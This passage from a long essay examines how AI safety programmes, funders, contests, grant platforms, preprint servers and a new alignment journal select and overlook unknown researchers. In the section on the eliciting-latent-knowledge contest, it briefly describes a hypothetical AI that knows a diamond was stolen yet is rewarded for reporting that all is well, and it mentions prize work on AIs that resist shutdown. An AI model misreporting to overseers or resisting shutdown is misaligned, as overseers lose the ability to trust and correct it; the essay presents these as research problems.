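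The formula weighted each applicant's research score by how close their experience was to the chosen topic, counting closely related experience in full, adjacent experience at 85% and distant experience at 60%. An applicant with a distant background who scored ten out of ten on everything would therefore get eight overall, and an accomplished physicist could lose to a less accomplished student of AI safety. That is defensible for a 12-week programme, which leaves little time to learn a new subject, but it makes MATS harder to get into for people whose main strength is knowledge from other fields.

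The analysis also compared applications with the ratings that mentors later gave participants. Scores on a standard coding test predicted admission well. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected applicant, the accepted applicant had the higher score 70% to 78% of the time. But coding scores had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings in any of three cohorts, and the analyst recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

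All the application features together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in those cohorts. Each calculation used fewer than 70 people, so some of the explained variation is probably due to chance. MATS found no single feature that strongly predicted ratings in all three cohorts. The analyst concluded that selectors can recognise people who are unlikely to succeed but mostly guess when they rank the best applicants.

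References from AI safety organisations helped applicants get into MATS more than any other kind. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* looked at 86 participants from one cohort. The 32 with such a reference averaged 7.65 out of ten from their mentors, and the others 7.31. The reference did not help predict mentors' ratings once the analysis accounted for reviewers' other scores. Participants with a reference from a machine learning academic averaged 7.18, about half a point below those without one.

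These results suggest that contacts in the field help applicants get selected but give selectors little new information. The analyst nonetheless recommended pointing out references from such contacts to mentors, which would favour people with contacts for very little gain in accuracy.

The ratings are seriously limited because MATS can rate only the people it admits. If coding skill matters but almost everyone admitted already codes well enough, the remaining differences would have little effect on their research. The coding test would then look useless even if it had kept out hundreds of people who couldn't do the work. Similarly, if a good reference gets some weaker applicants in, and applicants without one need to be stronger in other ways, the two groups will perform much the same once admitted. The data are therefore better evidence about how to choose among strong applicants than about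 whom to reject.

People inside the field disagree about what MATS should select for. In late 2025 Habryka claimed that the typical participant had become worse over several cohorts and that half couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Someone from MATS disagreed, saying that mentors' ratings and technical scores had consistently risen. The later analysis supports neither claim, since average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 across four cohorts. But mentors may have changed what they reward, since both sides agreed that newer mentors cared more about running experiments and less about strategy.

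One mentor in that discussion thought participants needed "legible" projects for their careers, even when the mentor wanted them to sit and think. The mentor had begun selecting people who wouldn't feel pressure to produce them. An applicant with no PhD or coding skills had struggled to find a mentor who offered time for open-ended thought. So Wei Dai's worry about neglected problems applies to training as well as grants.

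### The AI Safety Camp dispute

AI Safety Camp, an online, part-time programme, deliberately sets a lower bar. Its organisers say it finds talented people whom MATS and similar programmes miss. Anyone can apply to lead a project, whether or not they are an established researcher, but they must write a plan and explain how the project could reduce the danger from AI.

In early 2024 AI Safety Camp was running out of money, and its organisers, Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen, appealed for donations. Former participants were dismayed. One guessed that the camp was less useful than MATS but about 50 times cheaper. Another, who worked at Apollo Research, gave €5,000 and said that four of the six people on the company's interpretability team had attended a camp. This is good evidence that capable people attended, though they might have entered the field without it.

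One sceptic thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for refusing the camp money, and asked if anyone had written the case against it. A cautious second funder reasons the same way, taking an earlier refusal as a sign that the project may be weak. Critics in the thread pointed out that the organisers had paid for the favourable evaluation they cited, that the camp's list of papers was short, and that a programme with stronger mentors might use the money better.

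They also questioned Ellen's judgement. Ellen believes that nobody can make AGI safe and had promoted another writer's argument for this. Paul Christiano had said that the scientific community would probably consider the writing crankery. Ellen replied that people should check whether the reasoning holds, but admitted that some of the posts had been too unpolished to share. Ellen accepted only projects that aimed to stop AI development. Linsefors, who thought alignment was probably possible, chose most of the projects and accepted a wider range.

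In response to the other criticisms, the organisers said that papers were a poor measure of a programme for beginners and pointed to about 50 pieces of research, including forum posts. The evaluation's main author had no connection with the camp, but a colleague had attended an early edition. Linsefors thought it "kind of insane" to believe that only programmes with the best people and mentors were worth running, because hundreds of others could benefit from some guidance.

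Funders' decisions suggest that they disagreed. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $200,000 for the camp, $110,000 of it as a pledge to match other donations. The evaluators who focused on freedom recommended all of it, and the main group recommended nothing. The camp survived because applicants in that round needed support from only some of the evaluators. With a single funder and a single group of evaluators, it might have closed.

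### Habryka's criticism of Open Philanthropy

Habryka has accused Open Philanthropy of excluding the people who built the field. In a 2024 discussion he wrote that it might no longer want to fund any organisation he had historically been excited about, though he later added two exceptions. He listed MIRI, his own organisation Lightcone Infrastructure and several training programmes among the excluded, along with founders such as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. He thought the funder now wanted grantees who posed no risk to its reputation, said nothing strange or controversial and avoided anything associated with the political right. He believed it would never state these conditions, so grantees had to guess them from who lost funding.

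Habryka had a stake in this, since Lightcone had lost its funding, and he said parts of his account were speculative. But he also said several of the funder's staff had confirmed one part to him, that an organisation working in certain areas could lose support for everything else it did.

One researcher in the discussion called the claim about founders obviously false, because many early figures worked for AI companies or governments and didn't need grants. The researcher also thought the funder's political influence could be worth more than all its AI safety grants, so protecting its reputation was a sensible trade. Another person pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given Bostrom's institute at Oxford £13.3 million in 2018. Habryka answered that he was describing a recent change and that the funder had supported nearly everyone on his list as late as 2022.

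Open Philanthropy's side appears in a reply to a different critic, Ozzie Gooen, who writes about effective altruism and had asked for more clarity about what the funder and the movement owed each other. Someone who appears to be Dustin Moskovitz, the funder's main donor, replied that making the funder accountable to a community was difficult in both practice and theory, and that making the community accountable to the funder was just as hard. In this account, the funder couldn't stop members of the movement from doing things that reflected badly on it. It could only withhold money afterwards, which would badly damage its reputation in the community.

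The reply explains why a donor would worry about reputation, but it doesn't address Habryka's complaint that applicants can't see the rules. A funder may reasonably decline to pay for work that would embarrass it, but if it doesn't give that reason, the rejected applicant and the next funder may conclude that the research was bad. In a milder example of the same problem, Gooen had learned only by hearsay that the organisation had closed its team for comparing priorities. The team's former leader then explained openly that the team had never found a useful enough role.

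Many of the people on Habryka's list found money elsewhere. In 2025 Tallinn's evaluators recommended about $5.3 million, or 15% of the round, for five recipients that were on the list or had founders on it: MIRI, Lightcone, the training organisation FABRIC, John Wentworth, and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. The AI Futures Project received more than any other recipient. Moskovitz also donated in the first round of Habryka's new funding platform.

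Reputation is a separate test from credentials or format. Bostrom and Yudkowsky are both well known, but a new researcher with no record might well pass this test more easily than either. This also complicates the idea that a single group of insiders favours its own members, since some of the best-connected people in the field were among those who complained most loudly of exclusion in 2024.

### Applications nobody sees

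Every funder described here publishes some information about the people it chose but almost none about those it refused. To show donors what projects near its funding threshold looked like, the Long-Term Future Fund wrote fictional examples based on real applications. This protected applicants, who might not want a future employer to read about their failed applications, but it also prevented outsiders from reassessing the decisions.

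Even the lists of successful applicants are incomplete. In the 11 months to March 2024, 25 of the fund's 141 grantees asked it to hide their names and another 13 asked for no public report. These 38 received about a quarter of the money. Zhang, who suspected that some of them just found public funding annoying, had become slightly less willing to make anonymous grants.

Repeat applicants may be the best evidence about past rejections. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of applicants for the summer 2026 cohort had applied before, and MATS says it routinely accepts people after numerous attempts. Some of them must have improved between attempts, while others may have been good enough the first time. The application form asked only whether a person had applied before, so the analyst couldn't tell which cohort had rejected them or compare their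 old and new applications. MATS also put about 63 people on its waiting list that summer. If it compared the later careers of those who never got a place with the careers of people it only just admitted, it could begin to estimate how many good researchers it rejects.

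## Prizes, open calls and new funding platforms

Funders that choose people by references and track records have trouble finding out whom they miss. They could learn some of this by letting anyone enter and seeing who does well. Alignment researchers have tried this with contests, and in 2026 two new platforms applied the idea to grants.

### Contests for ideas

In November 2017 Paul Christiano, the LessWrong user Vladimir Slepnev and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz launched the AI Alignment Prize, offering $5,000 for new writing on alignment. Anyone could enter by publishing a post or a paper. The prize drew more than 40 entries, and the organisers raised the total to $15,000. Scott Garrabrant won first prize for classifying the ways a measure stops being useful once somebody optimises for it. Other researchers took up his categories, but he was not new to the field, since he already worked at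 MIRI.

The prize rewarded at least one relative newcomer. Alexander Turner, a doctoral student who had only recently begun to write about alignment, won money in the third round, in 2018, for posts on how to stop an AI from causing unwanted side effects. He turned the idea into published research, and the Long-Term Future Fund later supported him several times. But fewer people entered as the contest went on, and the organisers ended it after four rounds.

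The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, ran a much narrower contest in early 2022. It offered $5,000 to $50,000 for proposals on "eliciting latent knowledge", which means training an AI to report what it knows. For example, suppose an AI guards a diamond and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the lens. The AI might know about the theft, but people who see only the camera feed would reward it for reporting that all is well.

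The centre judged each proposal by looking for a case where it would fail. It had already published a long technical report with many such cases, so entrants could test their ideas before submitting them. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the full $50,000, and the problem remained unsolved. One of the larger prizes went to Sam Marks, then a doctoral student in mathematics, who later joined Anthropic.

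This is an encouraging result for outsiders who do theory, because a counterexample counts against a proposal no matter who finds it. But it required a question precise enough to have counterexamples. The centre chose that question, so anyone who thought it was the wrong one had nothing to submit.

Winning the contest could give an outsider money and the personal contacts that other funders look for. Lightspeed Grants, a 2023 funding round run by Habryka's organisation, listed a $72,000 grant for a "research & networking retreat" for the contest's winners among the earlier grants it considered particularly good.

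The AI Alignment Awards, which announced winners in 2023, offered prizes for work on two problems. One was how to build an AI that neither resists shutdown nor tries to cause it. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, won a prize for theorems that show why this is hard. He later proposed a solution and helped test it by training simple artificial agents. Thornley came from another discipline, though his institute had close ties to effective altruism.

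Entrants to the AI Alignment Prize published their work openly, and the Alignment Research Center's staff could see who had written to them, so neither contest shows whether judges would have chosen differently without knowing the entrants' names. Contests also leave most of the cost with the entrants, whereas a grant pays people before they do the work. In the 2022 contest, 141 of the 197 proposals earned nothing, which matters far more to someone living on savings than to a salaried researcher.

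### Applying in public

*We’re building grantmaking.ai* (2026), from a team led by the developer Matt Brooks, argues that most opportunities to fund AI safety work sit "behind insider networks", in private emails and chat channels. Each new donor has to gather the same information from scratch, and outsiders can't tell whether a project is fully funded or will run out of money next month.

The proposed remedy is a public database with a profile for every organisation and independent researcher who doesn't object to one. Applicants can add how long their money will last and where else they have applied, and reviewers can add their opinions. If people keep their profiles up to date, another funder will no longer have to guess why a project is short of money.

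The team tested the platform with a $1 million round, announced in late June 2026 in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*. Grants ranged from $5,000 to $50,000, a size the team thought large funders struggle to evaluate at reasonable cost. Individuals could apply without a legal entity, and the team aimed to make all decisions by 28 July. People who wanted to change careers could also apply, but their applications had to rest on work they had already done, so they still needed a smaller contribution to point to.

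One volunteer with a full-time job replied that $5,000 would not help, because they needed enough to quit. Brooks advised asking for the minimum that would make the move possible, such as $30,000 for six months, and accepting an all-or-nothing answer. Another person told the volunteer that the field seemed to have plenty of money and too few great applicants. Three years earlier, Lightspeed Grants had received about 600 requests, and one evaluator expected it to fund only a small part of what deserved support.

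Three people judged the applications, according to *grantmaking ai* (2026), a page by Manifund, the platform that distributes the money. They were Ryan Kidd, who heads MATS; Gavin Leech, who has a PhD in AI and co-founded the consultancy Arb Research; and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and forecaster who has given more than $1.5 million to charity. Leech said he wanted, among other things, "weird maybe-cool ideas". Few funders in the field have said that publicly, and an outsider with a strange idea would know which judge to approach.

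The most unusual part of the round was the $100,000 that the team set aside for people who wrote the best comments on others' applications, to give away as grants. That left $900,000, enough for between 18 and 180 grants. Grantmakers are normally appointed, but here a stranger could earn the role by writing good reviews under applications that anyone could read.

It depends on who decides which comments are good. When a reader asked about the platform's risks, Brooks listed "popularity contests", poor reviews that steer money to harmful projects, and public criticism that hurts people. He thought the team could manage all of them. Another reader worried that reviewers would follow the first few comments or the names they recognised, and suggested collecting their views privately before showing them the discussion. The team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided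 against it for this round.

Letting reviewers see one another's scores before submitting their own was probably a mistake, because reviewers who copy one another add no evidence. Hiding the scores until all three are submitted would take almost no effort, and the team could still publish everything afterwards.

Public applications may also deter people who want anonymity, as some of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees did, since strangers can comment. The team first promised to make every application public but later settled for "mostly public", with room to keep sensitive details private. The benefit is that outsiders can read many of the applications that fail.

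### How Lightcone Commons divides the bill

Oliver Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons, opened later that summer on a larger scale. He expected funders to give away $15 million to $25 million in the first round, with further rounds every three months. Individuals, charities and companies can apply. The application has four required parts: the applicants' current work, their plans for the money, the people involved, and practical details. Applicants can arrange the first three as they like and keep editing after they submit.

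An applicant therefore needs no particular format, and can write as plainly as the LessWrong moderators ask newcomers to. But an earlier open call by the effective altruism movement also used short forms, and its organisers admitted in *effective altruism grants project update* that projects that are hard to describe briefly had been at a disadvantage. Staff rejected 413 of 722 applications, about 57%, in the first round of screening.

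Lightcone Commons divides money using a version of the S-Process. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which used the method first, says the S stands for "simulation" because participants can try out many ways of delegating their decisions before they commit. In the version Lightspeed Grants used in 2023, software first spent each evaluator's budget as if nobody else were taking part. If four evaluators each gave $1,000 to the same group, the software returned $750 to each, leaving the group with a total of $1,000. The refunds went to the evaluators' next choices, and the software repeated the cycle until there was almost nothing left to refund.

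On the new platform, funders can rank projects themselves, or rank evaluators and have their money allocated according to the evaluators' lists. Funders who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to their total budgets.

Suppose one funder is giving away $10 million and another $5 million. Both back the same project, the larger funder until the project's total funding reaches $100,000 and the smaller until it reaches $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so the larger funder pays about $66,700 and the smaller about $33,300. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone, for a total of about $83,300.

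The project gets $150,000, the most that either funder wanted it to have. If the larger funder had thought it worthless, the smaller one could still have paid for all of it, because nobody on the platform can block anyone else's grant. The Long-Term Future Fund averaged its managers' scores, so two doubtful managers could outweigh one enthusiast. On the platform, an unusual project needs only one supporter with a budget. Bad projects can get funded this way too, and the platform relies on funders to stop following evaluators who pick them.

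Splitting the cost also lets funders support projects further down their lists. The larger funder would have paid the whole $100,000 on its own, so splitting leaves it $33,300 for whatever it ranked next. Habryka advises evaluators to list considerably more projects than their own budgets would cover. Longer lists give projects that nobody ranks first a better chance of funding.

Habryka's tentative list of funders for the first round added up to about $24 million, with more than 60% from two donors who already paid for much of the field. Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz offered about $5 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which was closing, put in about $2 million.

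### Who reads the applications

Zvi (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, described an open process that got more applications than its evaluators could handle. He had just served as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund for the fourth time. The round had over 200 applications even after the fund had filtered out those without an initial endorsement, and evaluators were supposed to spend 30 hours in total, or about nine minutes per application. He spent longer, in some such rounds several times longer, and still felt "starved for time". He wrote that nobody could keep that many projects in mind at once and that the process was breaking down.

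Lightcone Commons deals with this by letting evaluators ignore most applications and stick to subjects they know. Zvi planned to skip anything outside his main interests. Habryka also dropped the older fund's rule that applicants need a speculation grant to compete on equal terms. Someone familiar with that fund pointed out that its evaluators could already admit applicants without one, but Habryka still wouldn't have told anyone that the grant was optional in practice.

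In exchange, applicants lost the guarantee that at least one evaluator would investigate each application in a round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered this, at least historically, but Lightcone Commons does not. Its staff read every application first and attach several ratings of one to five stars, subject labels and a score from Pangram, the AI detector that the EA Forum uses. Evaluators with thousands of applications to choose from will presumably start with those that have the most stars. If the staff underrate an unknown person's project, perhaps nobody else will open it.

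A commenter asked Habryka whether the staff would only check that applications were clear and complete, or would judge impact by their own criteria before the evaluators saw them. If the star ratings reflect impact, a few employees have more influence over unknown applicants than any of the named evaluators, though no funder has chosen to follow those employees. Lightcone could measure this influence by hiding the stars on a random tenth of applications and comparing the share that get funded with the share for the rest.

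The evaluators' pay may also work against small projects. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform charges another 3%. An evaluator who directs $2 million earns $40,000, whether the money goes to four organisations at $500,000 each or to 80 people at $25,000 each. The 80 small grants take far more reading, which the fee doesn't reward. Evaluators who care about their reputations may do that reading anyway, since funders can see their lists and explanations.

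Seven evaluators had confirmed by the launch: Zvi, Yudkowsky, Habryka himself, MIRI's president Nate Soares, Caleb Parikh of the Long-Term Future Fund, the blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand, and Yafah Edelman of the research group Epoch AI. A new evaluator has to come with a funder or be chosen personally by Habryka. Pseudonymous evaluators may take part, but he expects them to attract less money because funders can't look them up.

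The platform is therefore open to applicants, but its pool of judges is fairly closed. Academics could fairly complain that none of the seven judges was chosen as a university researcher. Critics who speak for lay contributors have less reason to object, because Yudkowsky had no academic credentials when he started and several of the others made their names by writing online. These judges may well be more tolerant of unusual backgrounds than a panel of professors, but they are not obviously better at recognising good work that contradicts what they have argued for years.

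Lightspeed Grants openly said that it chose its five or so evaluators partly for their "networks including applicants/references". Knowing the applicants saves evaluators a lot of time, but it puts applicants unknown to any of them at a disadvantage, because they have to rely on their written application while others have an evaluator who can vouch for them.

Zvi, who has a stake because he earns the evaluator's fee, thinks new donors would do worse without such a platform. He expects a lot of money from people who can soon sell shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. He thinks that by default it will go to "legible, safe choices" and to cautious organisations that all make the same mistakes, and that small or strange projects will miss out. One of his readers asked whether applicants should study the projects that effective altruists usually fund or whether copying them would count as gaming the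 system, a question that people who already know the field don't have to ask.

Some applicants are hard to fund because of where they live, regardless of how their work is judged. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* warns that it is close to impossible to send money to Russia or India. A reader in India argued that the difficulty applies to charitable grants, and that the platform could pay for research under an ordinary contract. Habryka called this a fair point and said he would look into it. Another reader added that working as an independent researcher from India was already quite difficult.

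Lightcone Commons has since decided its first round and published a report of the results on its website. Finding out how many recipients were unknown would require checking their earlier grants, for example in Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources. The number with no earlier grant would then have to be compared with the number of unknown people who applied, as with the universities on Tallinn's list. No such count seems to exist yet for Lightcone Commons or grantmaking.ai, so the claim that they help unknown applicants is still based on their rules.

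### Grants of a few hundred dollars

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, funded 77 requests through its rapid grants programme over a few months, for a little over $50,000 in all, or about $650 each. The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant was more than 60 times as large. Most of BlueDot's grant money paid for computing to test models, train small ones or repeat published safety research. BlueDot has since raised its limit to $10,000 and widened the scope to events and other projects. It aims to answer applications in about five working days.

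A few hundred dollars could let someone with a finished plan but no computer to run it on produce the small, checkable result that readers ask of newcomers. Joshua Clymer's $1,500 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund did roughly this. A funder also loses so little on a failed $650 grant that it can afford many failures.

But strangers got few of these grants. Most went to people who had taken BlueDot's courses or helped to teach them, and the programme is still for BlueDot's own community, loosely defined to include "wider" members. Staff sometimes invited people to apply. One practical reason for favouring this community is that the staff already know something about their own students, whereas paying an expert to spend two hours on each request could use up a good part of a $650 grant. The smallest grants are therefore the hardest to open to everyone. A course is a much easier way in than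 MATS, and joining one may be the best option for an outsider with a small project.

### A blog's open call

Astral Codex Ten, the blog that introduced a wide audience to Janus's work on simulators, runs an open call for projects on any subject. According to its *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), 42 of 654 applicants, about 6%, received grants. The grants paid for projects as varied as zinc-rich corn, air purifiers in schools and an algorithm for finding asteroids. At least five concerned AI, including one of $15,000 to train language models to report accurately on how they make decisions.

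One unusual AI grant provided $5,000 to generate about 5,000 novels in which AI turns out well. Some critics say that stories about dangerous AI may teach models to behave dangerously, since models learn from what people write. The blog's author had joked that in that case a few thousand cheerful books would solve alignment, and a reader offered to produce them. The project probably won't work, but supporters of open calls hope for small bets like this on ideas that a conventional panel would laugh at. The blog's readers already knew the applicant from an earlier venture, though, so the grant wasn't a bet on a stranger.

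Several of the reasons for rejection were unrelated to merit. Astral Codex Ten told the other 612 applicants that many of them had great ideas, but that it had lacked money, faced complicated conflicts of interest, or been unable to study a project deeply enough to feel comfortable. It added that a few were suffering from "LLM psychosis". The first round had drawn almost the same number of applications, 656, and *ACX Grants Results* explained that the blog had turned some of them down because it couldn't find anyone qualified to evaluate them.

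More volunteers wouldn't have solved this. In 2025 about 100 people offered to evaluate or advise and were never called on, because no application clearly matched what they knew. An open call brings in projects that fall between specialities, and suitable judges for those are the hardest to find. A funder that refuses all such projects for lack of a suitable judge will lose some of its most original applicants.

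Other large open calls reject applicants at a similar rate. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries for the first round of its Alignment Project. It rejected about seven in eight at the first stage, invited 101 to submit full applications, and funded 60 of those. When more people apply and the funder doesn't add reviewers, a quick first review decides the outcome for nearly everyone.

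Even with good records, a funder may struggle to judge afterwards whether its grants succeeded. One earlier Astral Codex Ten grant recipient had campaigned for a new voting method in Seattle. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* reports that opponents put forward a rival proposal as a distraction, and that voters unexpectedly passed it. The blog was unsure whether to count this as a success, and work in alignment theory is at least as hard to evaluate.

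### The same people at several doors

Astral Codex Ten's grants for AI projects involve many of the same people as AI safety's own funding, which limits their use as an outside comparison. Habryka was one of the three named evaluators for AI, and Neel Nanda and Alexander Turner were among the outside consultants. Manifund handled the money, as it does for grantmaking.ai, and its founder, Austin Chen, evaluated grants for the blog and advises grantmaking.ai. Anton Makiievskyi, who paid for grantmaking.ai's $1 million round, also helped fund the blog's 2025 grants. Kidd and Leech, two of the three reviewers for the grantmaking.ai round, also make grants on Manifund.

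An applicant to all of these funders will encounter some of the same evaluators more than once. Lightcone Commons also imports applications from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund. This saves applicants a lot of form-filling and gives rejected projects another chance, which is worth most if a different person reads the application.

Overlap on this scale also produces conflicts of interest, and the funders handle them differently. Two of Astral Codex Ten's 42 grants went to projects run by its own evaluators, at $50,000 each. The blog disclosed this and brought in an outside funder to share the cost. On Manifund, a donor who praised Habryka's organisation added a public note about a conflict of interest. Lightcone Commons lets its evaluators recommend anyone and leaves funders to decide whom to trust. Parikh is an evaluator there and also runs two of the funds that put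 in money.

In *Giving Tuesday*, Zvi (2026) devoted most of the opening to Balsa Research, his own small nonprofit, which works on American shipping law and wanted to raise $650,000. He then gave his views on where else to donate and on Lightcone Commons, whose first round he had helped judge. His interests were clear to readers, including applicants he had passed over. But those applicants have no way to appeal, and on Lightcone Commons they might never learn whether he had opened their applications.

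## Papers, preprint servers and the Alignment Journal

Authors who submit a paper to a journal normally get an answer. Unlike a forum post, an accepted paper gives other researchers a fixed version to cite, assures readers that experts have checked it, and counts when universities hire and promote people. Officials and journalists also tend to trust peer-reviewed work more.

An accepted paper is especially useful to someone with no degree or job in the field, because it is a credential they can in principle earn without knowing anyone. In practice, they have to learn the format, find a server that will take the preprint and sometimes find someone to vouch for them.

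### How much alignment research appears in papers

Alignment researchers have never relied mainly on papers. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) gathered about 6,000 pieces of alignment writing from the years before ChatGPT. Only 18% were full-length papers, on arXiv or elsewhere. Posts on the Alignment Forum, blogs and personal websites made up 57%, and the rest were mostly wiki entries, newsletter summaries, and transcripts of talks and interviews. These figures count a two-page post the same as a 40-page paper, so they probably overstate how much of the field's thinking was informal. Even so, a piece of writing could count as alignment research without looking like a paper.

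The researchers classified posts by where they appeared, counting 2,138 Alignment Forum posts as alignment research and putting 28,259 LessWrong posts in a comparison group. This was reasonable, since LessWrong covers many other subjects. But members and moderators choose which LessWrong posts reach the Alignment Forum, so their choices partly determined what the study counted as alignment research. A good post by an outsider would have ended up in the comparison group if nobody promoted it.

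The study also found that formats vary by subfield, so the best format for an outsider depends on the topic. The researchers trained software to pick out new alignment papers from other AI research. Such software can work without the author's name, which could help unknown people. But it is trained on work that the field has already recognised, so it will probably miss a paper that uses unfamiliar terms.

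Citation and co-authorship records could help test the academics' complaint that AI safety researchers ignore neighbouring fields such as AI ethics. However, counting citations only in formal papers would leave out most of the writing in this collection. Alignment researchers could look more isolated than they are if they discuss outside work mainly in posts, or less isolated if they cite outsiders in papers to satisfy reviewers and ignore them elsewhere.

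### Preprint servers and unknown authors

arXiv restricts who can post. In January 2026 it stopped accepting a university email address as sufficient for a first-time author. A newcomer who hasn't already co-written an arXiv paper in the subject now needs an endorsement from an established author. In October 2025 arXiv's computer science section had also announced that it would take review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. It was receiving too many, partly because AI had made them quick to write.

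These rules make it harder to post surveys and position papers, which are the cheapest kinds of work for an outsider to produce because they need no laboratory or computing budget. Experimental papers are easier to post but cost more to produce, and their authors may still need an endorsement.

In August 2026 Julia Romano, a counsellor in West Virginia, described a similar problem on the Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. She had spent several years developing a questionnaire that screens for problems after childbirth, and submitted a paper on it to PsyArXiv, a preprint server for psychology. The moderator refused it because a brief search had found no relevant peer-reviewed publications by her, and called the decision final. Romano has three master's degrees and a published book. SocArXiv, a social science server on the same platform, later accepted the same paper.

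Romano concluded that a server can choose to judge the work and not the author's record. But a SocArXiv moderator, who thought they had probably accepted her paper, replied that they do check credentials and examine unknown authors much more closely. The moderator handles about 40 papers in a half-day shift, roughly six minutes each, and quickly rejects literature reviews by unknown people. Other moderators keep quitting because the work wears them out. SocArXiv and PsyArXiv therefore seem to differ less than Romano thought. Both took her missing record into account, though PsyArXiv stopped its review because of it and SocArXiv only looked more closely.

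The PsyArXiv moderator wrote that past publications mattered "for submissions in this format", so the moderator might have read a different kind of paper from an unknown author. Servers can judge papers by both credentials and format, asking for a publication record only for types of paper that are easy to fake.

One commenter suggested that servers post nearly everything and attach a "trust profile" to each paper, listing which signs of reliability it has or lacks, such as a verified identity, an affiliation and available data. This would have put Romano's paper online, but it might not have brought her many readers. People with little time could use the profile to skip unknown authors, just as Neel Nanda feared readers would skip posts with an AI label. A person who runs SocArXiv replied that screening is expensive but necessary, that the same policy had probably stopped plenty of bad papers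 that day, and that people who dislike the results should volunteer to help.

Small administrative rules can also delay outsiders. Many machine-learning conferences take submissions through the website OpenReview. According to the *Submission instructions* for the Algorithmic Learning Theory conference, a new OpenReview profile can take up to two weeks to be approved if the author has no institutional email address, while profiles with one are activated automatically. An independent researcher who finishes a paper and registers a week before the deadline could therefore miss it, even though a student with a university address could still submit.

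### Why alignment researchers started a journal

Dan MacKinlay, a former research scientist at Australia's national science agency, and Jess Riedel, a physicist at the company NTT Research, are the managing editors of the new Alignment Journal. They think every existing place to publish has a serious fault:

- Traditional journals are slow, expensive and conservative, and their reviewers often don't know the alignment literature.
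- Machine-learning conferences put too much weight on short-term improvements in what AI can do, and their reviewers are rushed and poorly motivated.
- Workshops are expensive to attend, filter poorly for quality and don't provide a formal publication.
- Forums and preprint servers are fast, but usually only the most popular work gets close attention from experts.

The last point supports the academics' complaint, this time from people inside the field. It also suggests that informal publishing is less open than it looks. Anyone can post, but an unknown author is unlikely to get the careful criticism that a popular one receives.

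The managing editors chose a journal over a conference because they wanted to publish continuously and recruit reviewers from other disciplines. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) gave a similar reason when it replaced its single annual deadline with year-round submissions. It explained that when all the papers arrive at once, editors end up assigning reviewers by availability rather than expertise.

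The Alignment Journal's forerunner was the proceedings of ILIAD, a conference series on mathematical approaches to alignment. Gietelink Oldenziel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, described the proceedings as a bridge between the Alignment Forum and academia. The first issue had nine papers. Its editors judged papers less by their novelty than by whether at least a few researchers would find them much more useful than anything already written. This is a good standard for outsiders, because explaining an obscure result clearly takes skill and time but no special access.

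For the second issue, tied to the 2025 conference ODYSSEY, the editors tested two ideas that they later adopted for the journal. They offered to pay reviewers, and they asked one reviewer of each accepted paper to write a "reviewer abstract", a public summary of what the paper contains, who should read it and what its weaknesses are. The editors told reviewers to describe each weakness and avoid an overall verdict, so that readers wouldn't have to trust the reviewer's reputation.

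One ODYSSEY paper, by Abram Demski, was about updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. In this theory, an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. According to Demski, the first proofs that such an agent would not want to replace its way of deciding were published only in 2025, and they relied on strong assumptions. Demski's paper was a new attempt at such a proof. The reviewer abstract praised it for making a vague idea precise, but warned that the mathematics was dense, the theorems still needed strong assumptions, and readers who wanted surprising proofs might be disappointed.

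The example shows what the formal format can add, since people had discussed the theory for about 16 years before anyone published proofs of this property. It also shows how a reviewer abstract could help an unknown author, whose main difficulty is getting a stranger to read the first page. In it, someone with the right expertise who has read the whole paper explains in a few paragraphs whether it is worth reading.

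The editors had expected authors and reviewers to argue over the abstracts, but there was very little conflict. At the Alignment Journal, authors who can't agree with the reviewer on the wording can withdraw the paper. This is weak protection for someone with no other publications, who has much more to lose by withdrawing than a professor does.

### Paying reviewers

ODYSSEY's editors offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for writing the abstract. Papers averaged about two and a half reviewers, so payments came to roughly $850 a paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer authors' replies after the conference.

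Before its launch, the Alignment Journal proposed a more detailed formula as a starting point:

Payment = quality × ($100 + $20 per page) + $100 per week early + $300 for the abstract

The quality multiplier is 1 for a standard review and 2 for an excellent one. Appendices don't count as pages, and the nominal deadline is four weeks. For a 20-page paper, the base payment is $500, which is $100 plus $20 per page. A standard review that arrives a week early earns another $100, for a total of $600. An excellent review of the same paper that arrives two weeks early earns $1,000 plus $200 for speed, and another $300 if the reviewer also writes the abstract, for a total of $1,500.

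| Paper and review | Base × quality | Speed | Abstract | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pages, standard, within three weeks | $500 | $100 | – | $600 |
| 20 pages, excellent, within two weeks | $1,000 | $200 | $300 | $1,500 |
| 5 pages, standard, within three weeks | $200 | $100 | – | $300 |
| 60 pages, standard, within three weeks | $1,300 | $100 | – | $1,400 |

The managing editors realised that this would encourage a cost-conscious editor to prefer short papers. They thought that could be appropriate, since long papers also take longer to review. LessWrong's moderators and MadHatter's readers likewise asked newcomers to be brief. An unknown author with a 60-page theory would do better to submit the five most important pages first, which would cost the journal less than a quarter as much per reviewer.

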